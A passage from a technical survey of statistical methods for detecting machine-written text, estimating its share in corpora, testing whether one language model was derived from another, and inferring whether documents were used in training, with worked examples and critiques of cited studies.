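Papers on detection refer to power as the true-positive rate and often report it at a fixed false alarm rate, such as 1%. The threshold should come from different texts than those used to measure the result, as in *AEyeDE*.

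In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose models whether a human or an AI had written each of 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the Pangram detector both caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Carbon flagged one and Pangram none. These counts are too small to rank the two, and the upper 95% bounds on their false alarm rates are about 0.05% for Carbon and 0.03% for Pangram. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram Labs.

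The researchers measured these low rates only on English texts that they trusted to be human-written. Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled as human. Some of those flags may be correct, since nobody verified who wrote the articles.

Power is lower when a model rewrites a person's draft. In a smaller sample, Carbon recognised 96.5% of the fully machine-written texts but only 78.6% of those in which a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or edited the prose. Part of this gap comes from the benchmarks' definition, which counts a text as machine-written even if a model changed only 2% of its words. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found that false alarm rates also depend on the definition of machine-written text, and that even Pangram's can be high under some definitions.

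An institution with an archive can calibrate a detector on its own writers. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) did this with applications submitted before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, rarely labelled these essays "AI". But when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted lower confidence, GPTZero's false alarm rate rose about tenfold. An archive becomes less suitable over time, because people who read a lot of machine text may start to write like it.

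### Estimating the share of machine text in a corpus

A journal editor may want to know what share of the journal's recent content came from a model, without needing to judge any one paper. Estimating that share is easier than judging individual papers, because the estimate can be accurate even when individual texts are ambiguous.

Let $\alpha$ now stand for the share of machine-written sentences in the corpus, not for the level of a test. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that a human-written sentence is $x$, and $Q(x)$ the same probability for a machine-written one. A randomly chosen sentence is machine-written with probability $\alpha$ and human-written with probability $1-\alpha$, so its distribution is the mixture

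$$(1-\alpha)P(x) + \alpha Q(x)$$

If the $n$ sentences are independent, their joint probability is a product of such terms, and its logarithm is

$$\ell(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\bigl[(1-\alpha)P(x_i) + \alpha Q(x_i)\bigr]$$

The estimate is the value of $\alpha$ that makes this log-likelihood largest. Liang and colleagues developed the method to study peer reviews at AI conferences. It has four steps:

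1. Generate machine text. They gave a model the conferences' reviewing instructions and had it review papers that people had reviewed before ChatGPT's release.
2. Estimate word frequencies. For each adjective $t$, they calculated the share $p(t)$ of human sentences that contain it and the share $q(t)$ of machine sentences that do. Treating the words as independent gives

$$P(x) = \prod_{t \in x} p(t) \prod_{t \notin x} \bigl(1 - p(t)\bigr)$$

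and $Q(x)$ follows from $q(t)$ in the same way.

3. Validate on known mixtures. They combined human and machine reviews that they had kept out of step 2, with machine shares from 0% to 25%, and checked that the method recovered those shares.
4. Maximise $\ell(\alpha)$ on the real corpus.

In validation, the estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true values. The best classifier tested, which labelled sentences one by one, was off by up to 11.2 points.

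The estimated share of machine text in reviews submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) was 10.6%, up from 1.6% a year earlier. It was 16.9% for EMNLP, a conference on language processing, while reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no significant increase. The estimate barely rose when a model corrected only typos and grammar, but text that a model had expanded from a reviewer's outline counted almost entirely as machine text.

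### A worked example with one word

Suppose the vocabulary contains a single word, which occurs in a share $p$ of human sentences and $q$ of machine sentences. If the share in the corpus is $r$, the likelihood is largest when the mixture predicts exactly this share:

$$r = (1-\alpha)p + \alpha q \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha = \frac{r-p}{q-p}$$

If the word occurs in 1% of human sentences, 5% of machine sentences and 2% of the corpus, then $\alpha = (2-1)/(5-1) = 0.25$.

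Now suppose that people in this field have always used the word more than other writers, in 1.5% of their sentences. The correct share is then $(2-1.5)/(5-1.5) = 0.14$. With 100,000 independent sentences, the 95% confidence interval around the first estimate would run from about 0.23 to 0.27 and exclude the correct value. The interval accounts for sampling error in the corpus but not for a wrong baseline, so collecting more sentences would narrow it without correcting the error.

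The machine rate can be wrong too, because it depends on which model the auditor used and how they prompted it. If the true machine rate were 3% instead of 5%, with the human rate at 1%, $\alpha$ would be 0.5. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) cites two studies that used different prompts and models on the same computer science abstracts and produced estimates of 35% and 18%.

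### Checking the baseline with a placebo

An auditor can test the human baseline on texts from before 2022, when the true share of machine-written text was close to zero. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) did this for computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. Liang and colleagues' method estimated that 13.1% of the review articles and 1.9% of the other papers were machine-written. Without a correction, the method would show more model use in review articles than in other papers even if there were no difference.

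Elazar and Antoniak corrected for this with the Rogan–Gladen adjustment, a formula that epidemiologists use to allow for the errors of a diagnostic test. If the method misses no machine text and gives an estimate of $\alpha_0$ on the placebo sample, the corrected share is

$$\frac{\hat\alpha - \alpha_0}{1 - \alpha_0}$$

In the one-word example, the placebo estimate would be $(1.5-1)/(5-1) = 0.125$, and the correction gives $(0.25-0.125)/0.875 = 0.14$, which is the right answer. The corrected estimates for 2025 were 28.2% for review articles and 18.9% for other papers. Pangram, which flagged no papers from before 2023, gave 43.3% and 23.3%. Both methods gave higher estimates for review articles than for other papers, but their estimates differed considerably.

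Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, ran the placebo test separately by country and field. They sorted journal papers into 18 countries or groups of countries and 13 fields, making 234 combinations. They took up to 2,000 abstracts published in 2020 from each combination and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite them. They estimated the machine-written share of 2021 abstracts using either one pooled baseline or a separate baseline for each combination.

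With the pooled baseline, the average false share was 4.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points between groups. The false share was at most about 1% for Russia but 9% for the United States. By field, it was below 1% in mathematics and the physical sciences, but 17% in economics and management and in the arts, humanities and education. This skewed pattern disappeared when Wu and Yao shuffled the country and field labels, so it came from real differences in how people write.

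The word-frequency method overstates machine use in English-speaking countries, probably because fluent academic English already contained more of the words that models favour. Early detectors had the opposite bias, penalising second-language writers for predictable text.

The group-specific baselines take both the human and the machine word frequencies from a group's own abstracts. They made comparisons between groups fairer by reducing the standard deviation between groups from 5.2 to 1.6 points, but the average false share remained at 4% to 5%.

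Wu and Yao then applied both kinds of baseline to papers from 2025. They compared the pooled estimates of machine use with the group-specific ones after subtracting the average difference between the two. Relative to that average, the pooled baseline overstated machine use in the United States, the United Kingdom, economics, psychology and computer science, and understated it in Russia, Brazil, Japan, mathematics and the biomedical sciences. The pooled estimate for a group where use was understated in this sense could still be too high.

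Group-specific baselines from 2020 also can't account for changes in human writing since then. Wu and Yao calculated their confidence intervals by resampling sentences, but sentences from the same abstract resemble one another, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

Differences between subfields need the same check. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimated that models had influenced 18.8% of abstracts in 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.0% to 22.4%. The estimate was 34.6% for construction journals and 12.9% for geotechnical ones. A placebo estimate for each subfield would show how much of this gap existed before 2022.

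### Recent estimates

Estimates for different corpora vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, analysed 207,111 papers, and Holzwarth and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million biomedical ones.

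| Texts | Estimate | Stated uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages with generated or AI-edited text, August 2026 | 24% | 22.9% to 24.4% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Astronomy papers with signs of model use, 2025 | 54% | 46% to 62%, or up to 26 points more with other baselines | Saad and Ting |
| Biomedical papers with signs of model use anywhere in the main text, December 2025 | 89% | Standard error of 3 points | Holzwarth and colleagues |

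Visokay and colleagues combined two detectors and estimated their error rates separately for different kinds of page, using pages from before 2022 as controls. Their interval includes the uncertainty about those error rates, which matters because a detector's power can vary greatly. One detector caught only 15% of the machine text in a benchmark of languages other than English, so they used it only on English pages.

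Holzwarth and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ without generating machine text. No word can occur in more than 100% of machine-assisted papers, so replacing $q$ with 1 in the one-word formula gives a lower bound on $\alpha$. In December 2025, the word "these" occurred in 50% of biomedical abstracts, while the trend up to 2022 predicted 33%. If the trend would otherwise have continued, at least (0.50 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 25%, of the abstracts showed a model's influence. Holzwarth and colleagues get higher bounds by counting papers that contain at least one word from a large set, and use the highest sufficiently precise bound as their estimate.

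This makes the estimate sensitive to the predicted human rate. Suppose 98% of papers contain a word from the set. If the trend predicts 90%, the bound is 80%, but if it predicts 94%, the bound is 67%.

Nobody can observe how people would write today if language models didn't exist. Saad and Ting therefore extended the human baseline beyond 2020 in three ways, which produced the extra 26 points in the table. They also ran the analysis on ordinary words that models have no reason to favour, where any machine use they detected would be an error. To learn how often assisted papers use the telltale words, they examined 392 papers whose authors had disclosed using a model. The excess of these words more than halved between 2023 and 2026 as authors adapted, so a method that assumed a constant excess would underestimate recent model use.

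How the share is defined can matter more than any of this. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, found that the average machine-written fraction of a paper was 19% in 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues used the same biomedical archive and estimated that 77% of that year's papers showed any sign of a model. The estimates are compatible in principle, because a paper with one machine-edited paragraph counts fully towards the second figure but adds little to the first.

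### Why a corpus estimate can't convict an author

In the one-word example, a quarter of the sentences were machine-written. The probability that a sentence containing the word is one of them is

$$\frac{\alpha q}{r} = \frac{0.25 \times 0.05}{0.02} = 0.625$$

More than a third of the sentences with the word are therefore written by humans. With the corrected human rate of 1.5%, the probability that such a sentence is machine-written falls to 0.36, so it is more likely to be human. Even this figure applies only to an average author. If someone has always used the word in 5% of their sentences, its appearance is no evidence of machine use.

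A share of 25% also doesn't show how the machine text is distributed. A quarter of the authors may have generated all of their text, or every author may have generated a quarter of theirs. Liang and colleagues say they don't believe many reviewers had ChatGPT write whole reviews.

The estimator is unreliable on a single document, because a document has too few sentences. With the single word above, a review of 20 sentences would give an estimate of $\alpha$ with a standard error of about 0.8. Using many words helps, but the baseline error remains. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, counted a text as machine-assisted if its estimated share was above 15%, which applied to 26.65% of reviews and 3.31% of papers at a recent ICLR. They used these labels to compare large groups of reviews, where some wrong labels are tolerable. Using the same threshold to judge individual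 authors could lead to many false accusations. In Wu and Yao's placebo sample, economics and management abstracts written before ChatGPT had an average estimate of 17%.

A detector calibrated on similar writers gives better evidence about a single text, but the probability that a flagged text is machine-written still depends on the base rate of machine-written text. Before accusing anyone, an investigator should look for evidence about that person's own work, such as earlier drafts or the document's edit history.

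## Testing whether one model was derived from another

A developer can derive a model from someone else's by fine-tuning it, pruning its layers or hidden units, splicing parts of it into a new design, or training a new model on its answers (distillation). Resemblance alone is weak evidence of any of these, because independently trained models also behave alike when their training text is similar.

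The random choices made during training, such as the starting weights and the order of examples, give better evidence because an independent developer can't reproduce them by chance. If a suspect model carries traces of one run's choices, it must have some connection to that run. An auditor who sees only the models' answers and knows nothing about their training has to rely on control models instead.

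### Comparing the weights

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test the null hypothesis that the weights of two models are independent. They treat only the starting weights as random. Two models with independent starting weights therefore count as independent even if they were trained on identical data or one was distilled from the other's answers.

The test relies on the fact that the order of the hidden units in each layer of a language model is arbitrary. Hidden units are small calculations, thousands per layer, whose results feed into the next layer. Swapping two units in a layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the model's outputs. Before training, the software draws every unit's weights from the same distribution, and standard training methods treat all the units alike. If the units had started in a different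 order, training would have produced the same model with its units in that order. A shuffled copy of the finished model is therefore exactly as probable as the original, and an auditor can make one without retraining.

The test has three steps:

1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, unit by unit.
2. Shuffle the units of one model many times, and measure the similarity again after each shuffle.
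3. Rank the real similarity among the shuffled ones to get the p-value.

If the models are independent, the suspect model contains no information about the order of the original's units, so the real similarity is exchangeable with the similarities computed after shuffling. If one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, unit 5 in one still resembles unit 5 in the other, and shuffling destroys the resemblance. With 99 shuffles, the p-value is then 0.01. The algorithm printed in the paper would return 0 here, but the reported results use the correct value.

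A formula gives smaller p-values without more shuffles. The auditor pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the total similarity is as large as possible. If a layer has $h$ units and unit $i$ is paired with unit $\pi(i)$, Spearman's rank correlation between the positions is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h} (\pi(i) - i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

Suppose a layer has five units and the pairing leaves three in place but swaps the last two, so $r = 0.9$. Of the 120 possible pairings, 5 have a correlation of at least 0.9, so the p-value is 5/120, or about 0.04. For layers with thousands of units, the t-distribution with $h-2$ degrees of freedom gives the p-value. The auditor can shuffle each layer separately, so the p-values of different layers are independent under the null hypothesis. Fisher's method combines $L$ of them by comparing $-2\sum \ln p_\ell$ with a chi-squared distribution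 with $2L$ degrees of freedom.

The p-value is valid if one of the two models meets the assumptions about starting weights and training. Training that set each unit's learning rate according to its position would violate them. The p-value's validity doesn't depend on how the other model was made or on anyone's training data, so developers who know how they trained their own model can rely on the result without trusting a rival. However, a rival can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the copied model's units, which doesn't change the model's outputs.

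Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. The p-values were extremely small for all 69 pairs of related models. One of these models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's own training, which is 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu, a leaked model from Mistral, derives from Llama 2 70B. Comparing the models' token probabilities would have been misleading, because Code Llama, which derives from Llama 2, was further from it by this measure than two independently trained models were.

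### Detecting a disguised copy

Zhu and colleagues also designed a test for copies with shuffled units or a changed architecture. In many current models, each hidden unit computes two numbers, called the gate and up projections, and multiplies them. Anyone who shuffles the gate projections has to shuffle the up projections in the same way, or the model's outputs change. The auditor feeds the same text to both models and pairs their units twice, once by gate values and once by up values. The test statistic is based on the correlation between the two pairings, so it does not depend on the order of the units. Both pairings recover the same shuffle if the suspect is a shuffled copy, but they should be unrelated if it is independent.

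No symmetry guarantees that they will be unrelated, so the result is not a proven p-value. For 141 pairs of independent models, the results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. But these pairs come from only six base models, which form 15 combinations, so they can't validate very small values. The researchers also trained two models on the same data with different starting weights and data orders. The results at four points in training were 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. Four independent p-values would include one this low about 10% of the time. The last result came after 18 billion tokens, which is early in a normal training run, so later points would be worth checking. A result of $10^{-60}$ is far outside anything seen for independent models, but an auditor can't treat it as a probability.

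The test is hard to evade by retraining part of the copy. Zhu and colleagues took a model derived from Llama 2 and retrained each of its 32 feed-forward layers from scratch, one at a time, with twice as many units. The test still detected the relationship in the retrained layer every time.

The same statistic can show which parts of one model came from which parts of another. Meta had disclosed that it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers compared each of the larger model's 32 blocks with each of the smaller model's 28, and counted a match if the result was below 0.0001. If the results behave like p-values, these 896 comparisons should produce only about 0.09 false matches. The matches suggested which blocks Meta had kept. In the first block, the 8,192 hidden units that remained came from throughout the original 14,336, not just the beginning.

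The paper used the simpler weight statistic, not this test, to compare individual parts of Mistral 7B and StripedHyena, a model with a different architecture. The results indicated that the two models shared an embedding layer and some attention matrices. The paper's abstract misattributes this finding to the test.

### Using the order of the training data

If a rival keeps its weights secret, developers can still test whether its model was derived from theirs by using a record of their own training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues call their method palimpsestic, after parchments that keep traces of earlier writing under later writing. Its basic statistic is the rank correlation between the suspect model's log-probabilities for the training examples and their positions in the training order.

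Some text is easy for any model to predict, which adds noise to the correlation. An independent reference model can remove much of it. If example $x_i$ came at position $t_i$, the suspect gives it probability $\mu(x_i)$ and the reference model gives it probability $\mu_0(x_i)$, the improved statistic is

$$\rho\left(\log\frac{\mu(x_i)}{\mu_0(x_i)},\; t_i\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation. The reference model cuts the number of tokens needed by about a factor of ten.

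The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. A p-value of $10^{-8}$ requires a correlation of about $5.6/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ examples. With a correlation of 0.01, that means about 315,000 examples, or 20 million tokens at 64 tokens per example. At 0.1, about 200,000 tokens are enough.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned versions of the open model families Pythia and OLMo, using 100,000 tokens for each Pythia model and 5 million for each OLMo model. The p-value was around $10^{-8}$ or lower for all but six. The three weakest results came from small models whose fine-tuning had made them much worse at predicting ordinary text. The order of OLMo's first pass through its data still gave a p-value below $10^{-10}$ after the model had trained on another 544 billion tokens, though the test needed 64 million tokens to detect it. The test can also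 work without access to log-probabilities, by estimating them from the suspect model's text responses.

One result revealed an error in the documentation of the public model pythia-2.8b-deduped. Its developers say they trained it on data without duplicates, but its log-probabilities matched the order of the version of the data with duplicates ($p = 10^{-60}$). When developers train several models on the same data in the same order, as Pythia's did, the test can link a suspect model to that order but not to one particular model.

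#### When the auditor has only a text

Kuditipudi and colleagues offer two methods for an auditor who has text but can't query the model that produced it. The one that uses less compute counts how many eight-token phrases from the text occur in each batch of the training data, then correlates these counts with the order of the batches. It needs a lot of text. The table shows the median p-values for text from a Pythia model, before and after 10% more training.

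| Tokens of text | Original model | After 10% more training |
|---|---|---|
| 640,000 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 1.28 million | 0.025 | 0.26 |
| 6.4 million | 0.002 | 0.093 |
| 19.2 million | 0.0003 | 0.044 |

According to the paper's abstract, the test needs several hundred thousand tokens, but by these figures it needs over a million to reach the 0.05 level reliably. A single social media account has too little text for that, though a whole platform might have enough.

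The other method needs only a few hundred tokens of text but a lot of computation. The developers start from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved near the end of training, and repeat the rest of the training several times with the data reshuffled. If the text came from the original model, it should be more probable under that model than under the retrained copies. The test statistic is the text's log-probability under the original model minus its average log-probability under the copies, divided by the standard deviation across the copies. With very small models, 320 tokens gave p-values below 0.001.

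These p-values are approximate because Kuditipudi and colleagues calculate them from the statistic using a normal distribution. The approximation is poor when there are few copies. For OLMo 2 7B they had only two, and they report a median p-value of 0.0014 from 640 tokens. A standard deviation estimated from two values is very unreliable. If the log-probabilities are normally distributed, the correct t-distribution gives a p-value of about 0.12 for the same result. A rank test could not give a p-value below 1/3 because it would compare only three models.

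The method also loses power if the rival fine-tunes the model. In the experiments with small models, this happened once the fine-tuning data reached about 1% of the size of the original training data, even with 32,000 tokens of text.

### Using only the models' answers

Most outsiders have neither the weights nor the training order. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares a suspect model's answers with those of its supposed parent and of control models. The auditor sends the same random prompts to every model and counts how often the first token of the suspect's answer matches that of each other model. The test indicates that the suspect was derived from the supposed parent only if it matches the parent significantly more often than it matches every control.

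Suppose the auditor uses 1,000 prompts and 20 controls. The suspect matches the supposed parent on 620 prompts and the closest control on 550. The average match rate is 0.585, so

$$z = \frac{0.620 - 0.550}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.585 \times 0.415 / 1000}} \approx 3.2$$

The one-sided p-value is about 0.0007, or 0.015 after multiplying by 20 to correct for the 20 comparisons. This correction is stricter than necessary. The closest control has the largest p-value, and Holm's method, which Nikolić and colleagues use, compares the largest p-value with the full 0.05. That is safe because a positive finding requires the test to reject for every control. If some control is truly as similar to the suspect as the supposed parent is, that control's test will reject at most 5% of the time, so a false alarm can't be more frequent than that.

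The z-test treats the two match counts as independent, although they come from the same prompts. McNemar's test would account for this pairing. If both models match the suspect on 400 of the prompts, then only the supposed parent matches it on another 220 and only the control on another 150, so z is $70/\sqrt{370}$, or about 3.6.

#### The missing sibling

The p-value of 0.015 accounts only for the choice of prompts, not for models that the auditor left out. It indicates that if the auditor drew new prompts, the suspect would probably still match the supposed parent more often than these 20 controls do.

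Suppose the suspect's developer started from a sibling of the supposed parent, another model fine-tuned from the same base. The suspect matches the sibling on 700 prompts. If the sibling is among the controls, the test correctly finds no evidence against the supposed parent, which has only 620 matches. If the sibling is missing, the test wrongly identifies the supposed parent as the source. More prompts would make this worse, since 10,000 prompts at the same match rates would give a $z$ of about 10 and make the wrong conclusion look almost certain.

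Results on real models show the same problem. Nikolić and colleagues tested two sets of public models, one of models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and one of models with under 1 billion. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80% to 90% of the true derivations, and 90% to 95% of its positive findings were correct. On the smaller models, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased the share of derivations found from 56% to 77%, but the share of positive findings that were correct fell from 95% to 92% because the larger sample revealed more similarities unrelated to derivation.

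The choice of controls mattered more. With four randomly chosen controls, only 55% of positive findings were correct for the larger models and under 10% for the smaller ones. The smaller models included specialised ones for medicine and programming, and a general-purpose model is a poor control for those. The rate of false accusations therefore depends on whether the controls include the suspect's closest independent relatives, and isn't equal to the stated level of 0.05.

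#### Returning several candidates

A model can have more than one ancestor, for example if someone fine-tunes a model that was itself fine-tuned. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that returns a set of likely ancestors instead of a single parent. The procedure measures how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect model's. It then tests the null hypothesis that all the candidates are equally far away, using a permutation test that shuffles the distances among the candidates separately for each prompt. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the procedure moves the closest candidate into the set and tests the rest again. It stops when the test no longer rejects.

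Qiu and colleagues claim that the set contains every true ancestor with probability at least $1-\alpha$ as the number of prompts grows without limit. With a fixed number of prompts, the guarantee doesn't bound the chance of missing an ancestor. The procedure misses an ancestor when a test fails to reject, and $\alpha$ limits only false rejections. With unlimited prompts, these failures disappear as long as the ancestors are closer to the suspect than the other candidates are. Consistent with this, a higher $\alpha$ led to fewer misses in the experiments where there were ancestors to find. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many unrelated models end up in the set.

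In practice, when two of the 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set contained both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 candidates. This took 100,000 prompts, but each was a short unfinished sentence that needed only a one-token reply.

Qiu and colleagues also propose using the p-value for the whole pool as a "non-infringement score", and take a high value to suggest that the suspect model was not derived from any model in the pool. This repeats the mistake of treating a large p-value as evidence for the null hypothesis. When the pool contained no ancestors of the suspect, the average score was above 0.85. Exact p-values average 0.5 when the null hypothesis is true, so these p-values were not well calibrated.

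#### Looking for shared mistakes

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that the source model gets wrong. Capable models often agree on the right answer, so sharing an unusual wrong answer is better evidence of a connection. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars work out how copies descend from one another by comparing the variants they share.

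Stemma selects 40 questions for each source model from 3,000 in MMLU, a public test of general knowledge. On each selected question, the source model must choose the same wrong answer by a wide margin even when the order of the options changes, and an unrelated model must rarely choose that answer. The auditor then asks the suspect model each question four times, with the options in different orders, and calculates how often it gives the source model's wrong answer. In an example with Qwen2.5 7B as the source, its instruction-tuned version agreed with it on 39 of the 40 selected questions, and a separately trained Qwen3 model agreed on 10. With 40 random questions, the counts were 32 and 21.

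Zhang and colleagues compared Stemma with Model Provenance Testing on 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. At a 1% false alarm rate, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs and Model Provenance Testing detected 19.4%. Much of this gap arose because many suspect models received their prompts in a chat format while the source model received plain text. This difference in format changes the first token of an answer more than it changes which option the model chooses. When every model received plain text, Stemma detected 89.8% of the related pairs and the best of four other methods detected 81.6%, though Model Provenance Testing was slightly better than Stemma at ranking related pairs above unrelated ones overall.

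Stemma gives a score, not a p-value. The 1% false alarm rate comes from the benchmark's 672 unrelated pairs, so it corresponds to about seven pairs and may differ for other model families. A rival who knew that the questions came from MMLU could train the suspect model to answer them differently. Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma as the only basis for an accusation.

### Detecting distillation

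Independence tests on weights can't detect distillation, because the student model can have its own random starting weights. But if the teacher's answers carry a watermark, they contain a pattern set by a random secret key, which a student trained independently of the teacher couldn't have learned.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that a student trained on watermarked answers picks up part of the watermark. With a green-list watermark, the student becomes slightly more likely to choose green tokens, but only after short token sequences that appeared in its watermarked training data. This signal is too weak to find in an ordinary sample of the student's text, so the auditor looks at sequences that are common in the teacher's watermarked text. An auditor with access to the student's weights can feed the student watermarked text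 and check whether the tokens it predicts are green. An auditor with text-only access has to generate answers from the student and score only the relevant sequences.

In both cases, the auditor tests the count of green tokens as for a single text. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and 25.2% of a million scored tokens are green. Then

$$z = \frac{0.252 - 0.25}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / 1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 4.6$$

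and the p-value is about 0.000002. An excess of 0.2 percentage points could easily come from a flaw in the counting, so the auditor has to follow two rules. They count each combination of sequence and token only once. They also skip any sequence that appears in the watermarked prompt, because a student that merely copies from its prompt would produce green tokens without ever having trained on the teacher's answers.

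Sander and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 7B on 14 million tokens of instructions and answers, 5% of which came from a watermarked teacher. With access to the weights, they got p-values of around $10^{-6}$ when only 0.1% of the teacher text they held had been in the training data, and below $10^{-30}$ when 10% of it had been.

#### Watermark Basins

The token-counting test loses power if the watermark depends on longer sequences, which are less likely to recur. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a test that doesn't need exact repetition and uses only the suspect's text. They report that Anthropic has watermarked the text of Claude models released since August 2026, so tests of this kind may soon have practical uses. Theirs has four steps:

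1. Collect the suspect's answers to questions on one subject, such as mathematics. Separately, collect the teacher's answers under the real key and under many decoy keys that nobody has used before.
2. For each collection, calculate the average gradient of a small separate model, which is the change to its weights that would make those answers more probable.
3. Remove the directions in which the gradients of clean models vary most. Clean models are public models that did not learn from the watermarked answers. These directions reflect the subject and the format of the answers, which all the models share.
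4. Measure how closely the suspect's remaining gradient points in the same direction as each key's, and rank the real key among the decoys.

Testing at the 0.001 level requires at least 999 decoy keys, with a set of teacher answers for each. The clean models are used only to remove the shared signal, and the p-value comes from the decoys. If the suspect model's answers are independent of the real key, the real and decoy keys are exchangeable and the p-value is exact.

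As with ByteMark, this exactness holds only on average over possible keys, so the provider should also run the test with its actual key on clean models that it didn't use in step 3.

Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models on a DeepSeek model's mathematical reasoning. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, their test detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The token-counting test detected 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases. Quantisation, pruning and further reinforcement learning did not prevent detection, but continued training on text without the watermark could weaken it.

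Chang and colleagues argue that the suspect's answers can depend on the key only through distillation, but a service that secretly forwards customers' questions to the teacher would also return text that depends on the key. An ordinary watermark test can check for this, because forwarded answers would carry the full watermark.

### Ancestry, direction and licences

Rejecting independence shows that two models are connected, but not how. Of the 69 related pairs Zhu and colleagues found, only 15 consist of a base model and one of its descendants. The other 54 each contain two descendants of the same base, and in many of these, neither model was derived from the other. The table shows which connections could lead to a positive result in each kind of test.

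| Test | Shared ancestor | Training on the original's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Independence tests on weights | Yes | No |
| Palimpsestic test | Only if the recorded order includes the ancestor's training | Possibly |
| Tests that compare answers | Yes | Possibly |
| Watermark tests | Only if the ancestor learned from watermarked text | Yes |

The palimpsestic test can also show the direction of copying. Suppose two companies both fine-tuned Llama 2, and one accuses the other of copying its version. A test on the weights would reject independence whether or not the accusation is true, because both models descend from Llama 2. But if the accuser shuffled its fine-tuning examples and recorded the order, the suspect's log-probabilities should correlate with that order only if the suspect descends from the accuser's version. Llama 2 existed before the shuffle, so it can't explain a correlation.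 But fine-tuning sets are often small, and with 10,000 examples a p-value of $10^{-8}$ would require a correlation of about 0.06. Without a record of the order, the auditor has to determine the direction from release dates, saved checkpoints and other documents.

Proof that one model was derived from another doesn't prove a breach of licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3 lets other companies build products from the model but, as Kuditipudi and colleagues note, requires them to state that they did. If a company complies, its model would still fail a test of independence. A company might also fine-tune an open model without knowing that the model's developer had distilled it from a competitor's answers in breach of the competitor's terms. A watermark test could correctly flag the company's model even though the developer, not the company, copied the answers.

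## Testing whether given documents were used in training

A publisher that suspects a developer of training on its archive has the documents but rarely has the developer's training records. The null hypothesis is that the developer trained the model without those documents. Membership inference is the attempt to recognise members, which are documents in the training data. This is difficult because an outsider can't observe how the model would treat the documents if it had never trained on them.

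### Scoring a single document

Training raises the probability that a model assigns to its training text, so the simplest membership score is the average log-probability of a document's tokens. This score is the negative of the loss that training reduces, and detectors of machine text use it to calculate perplexity.

*SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than ten refinements. Some average over only the least likely tokens, because assigning high probability to an unusual word is better evidence of training on the text than assigning it to a common one. Others adjust for how ordinary the text is.

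Loss-based scores mostly measure how predictable a document is, so a formulaic press release can score higher than an odd poem even if the model trained only on the poem. A reference-based score takes the document's average log-probability under the suspect model and subtracts its average under another model, ideally one that differs only in not having trained on the document. Suppose the suspect model gives the press release an average log-probability of −2.0 per token and the poem −4.0, and the reference model gives them −2.0 and −4.1. The press release has the higher loss-based score, but its reference-based score is 0, while the poem's is 0.1.

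The usual measure of such a score is the AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Early papers reported AUCs of up to 0.8, but many of them took members from before a model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. Meeus and colleagues trained a classifier on word counts alone, without querying any language model, and tested it on six such datasets, where it often separated members from non-members better than the published methods.

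*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using the order of training. Developers shuffle their data, so the texts used before and after a saved checkpoint differ only by chance. At that checkpoint, the earlier texts are members and the later ones are non-members. "Blind" classifiers, which use only the texts and not the model, had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505 on this split. Six membership scores, tested on five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance. These results show that any signal in the scores is weak, but the standard errors were about 0.013, so the experiment could easily have missed a true AUC of 0.52.

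### How much the reference model helps

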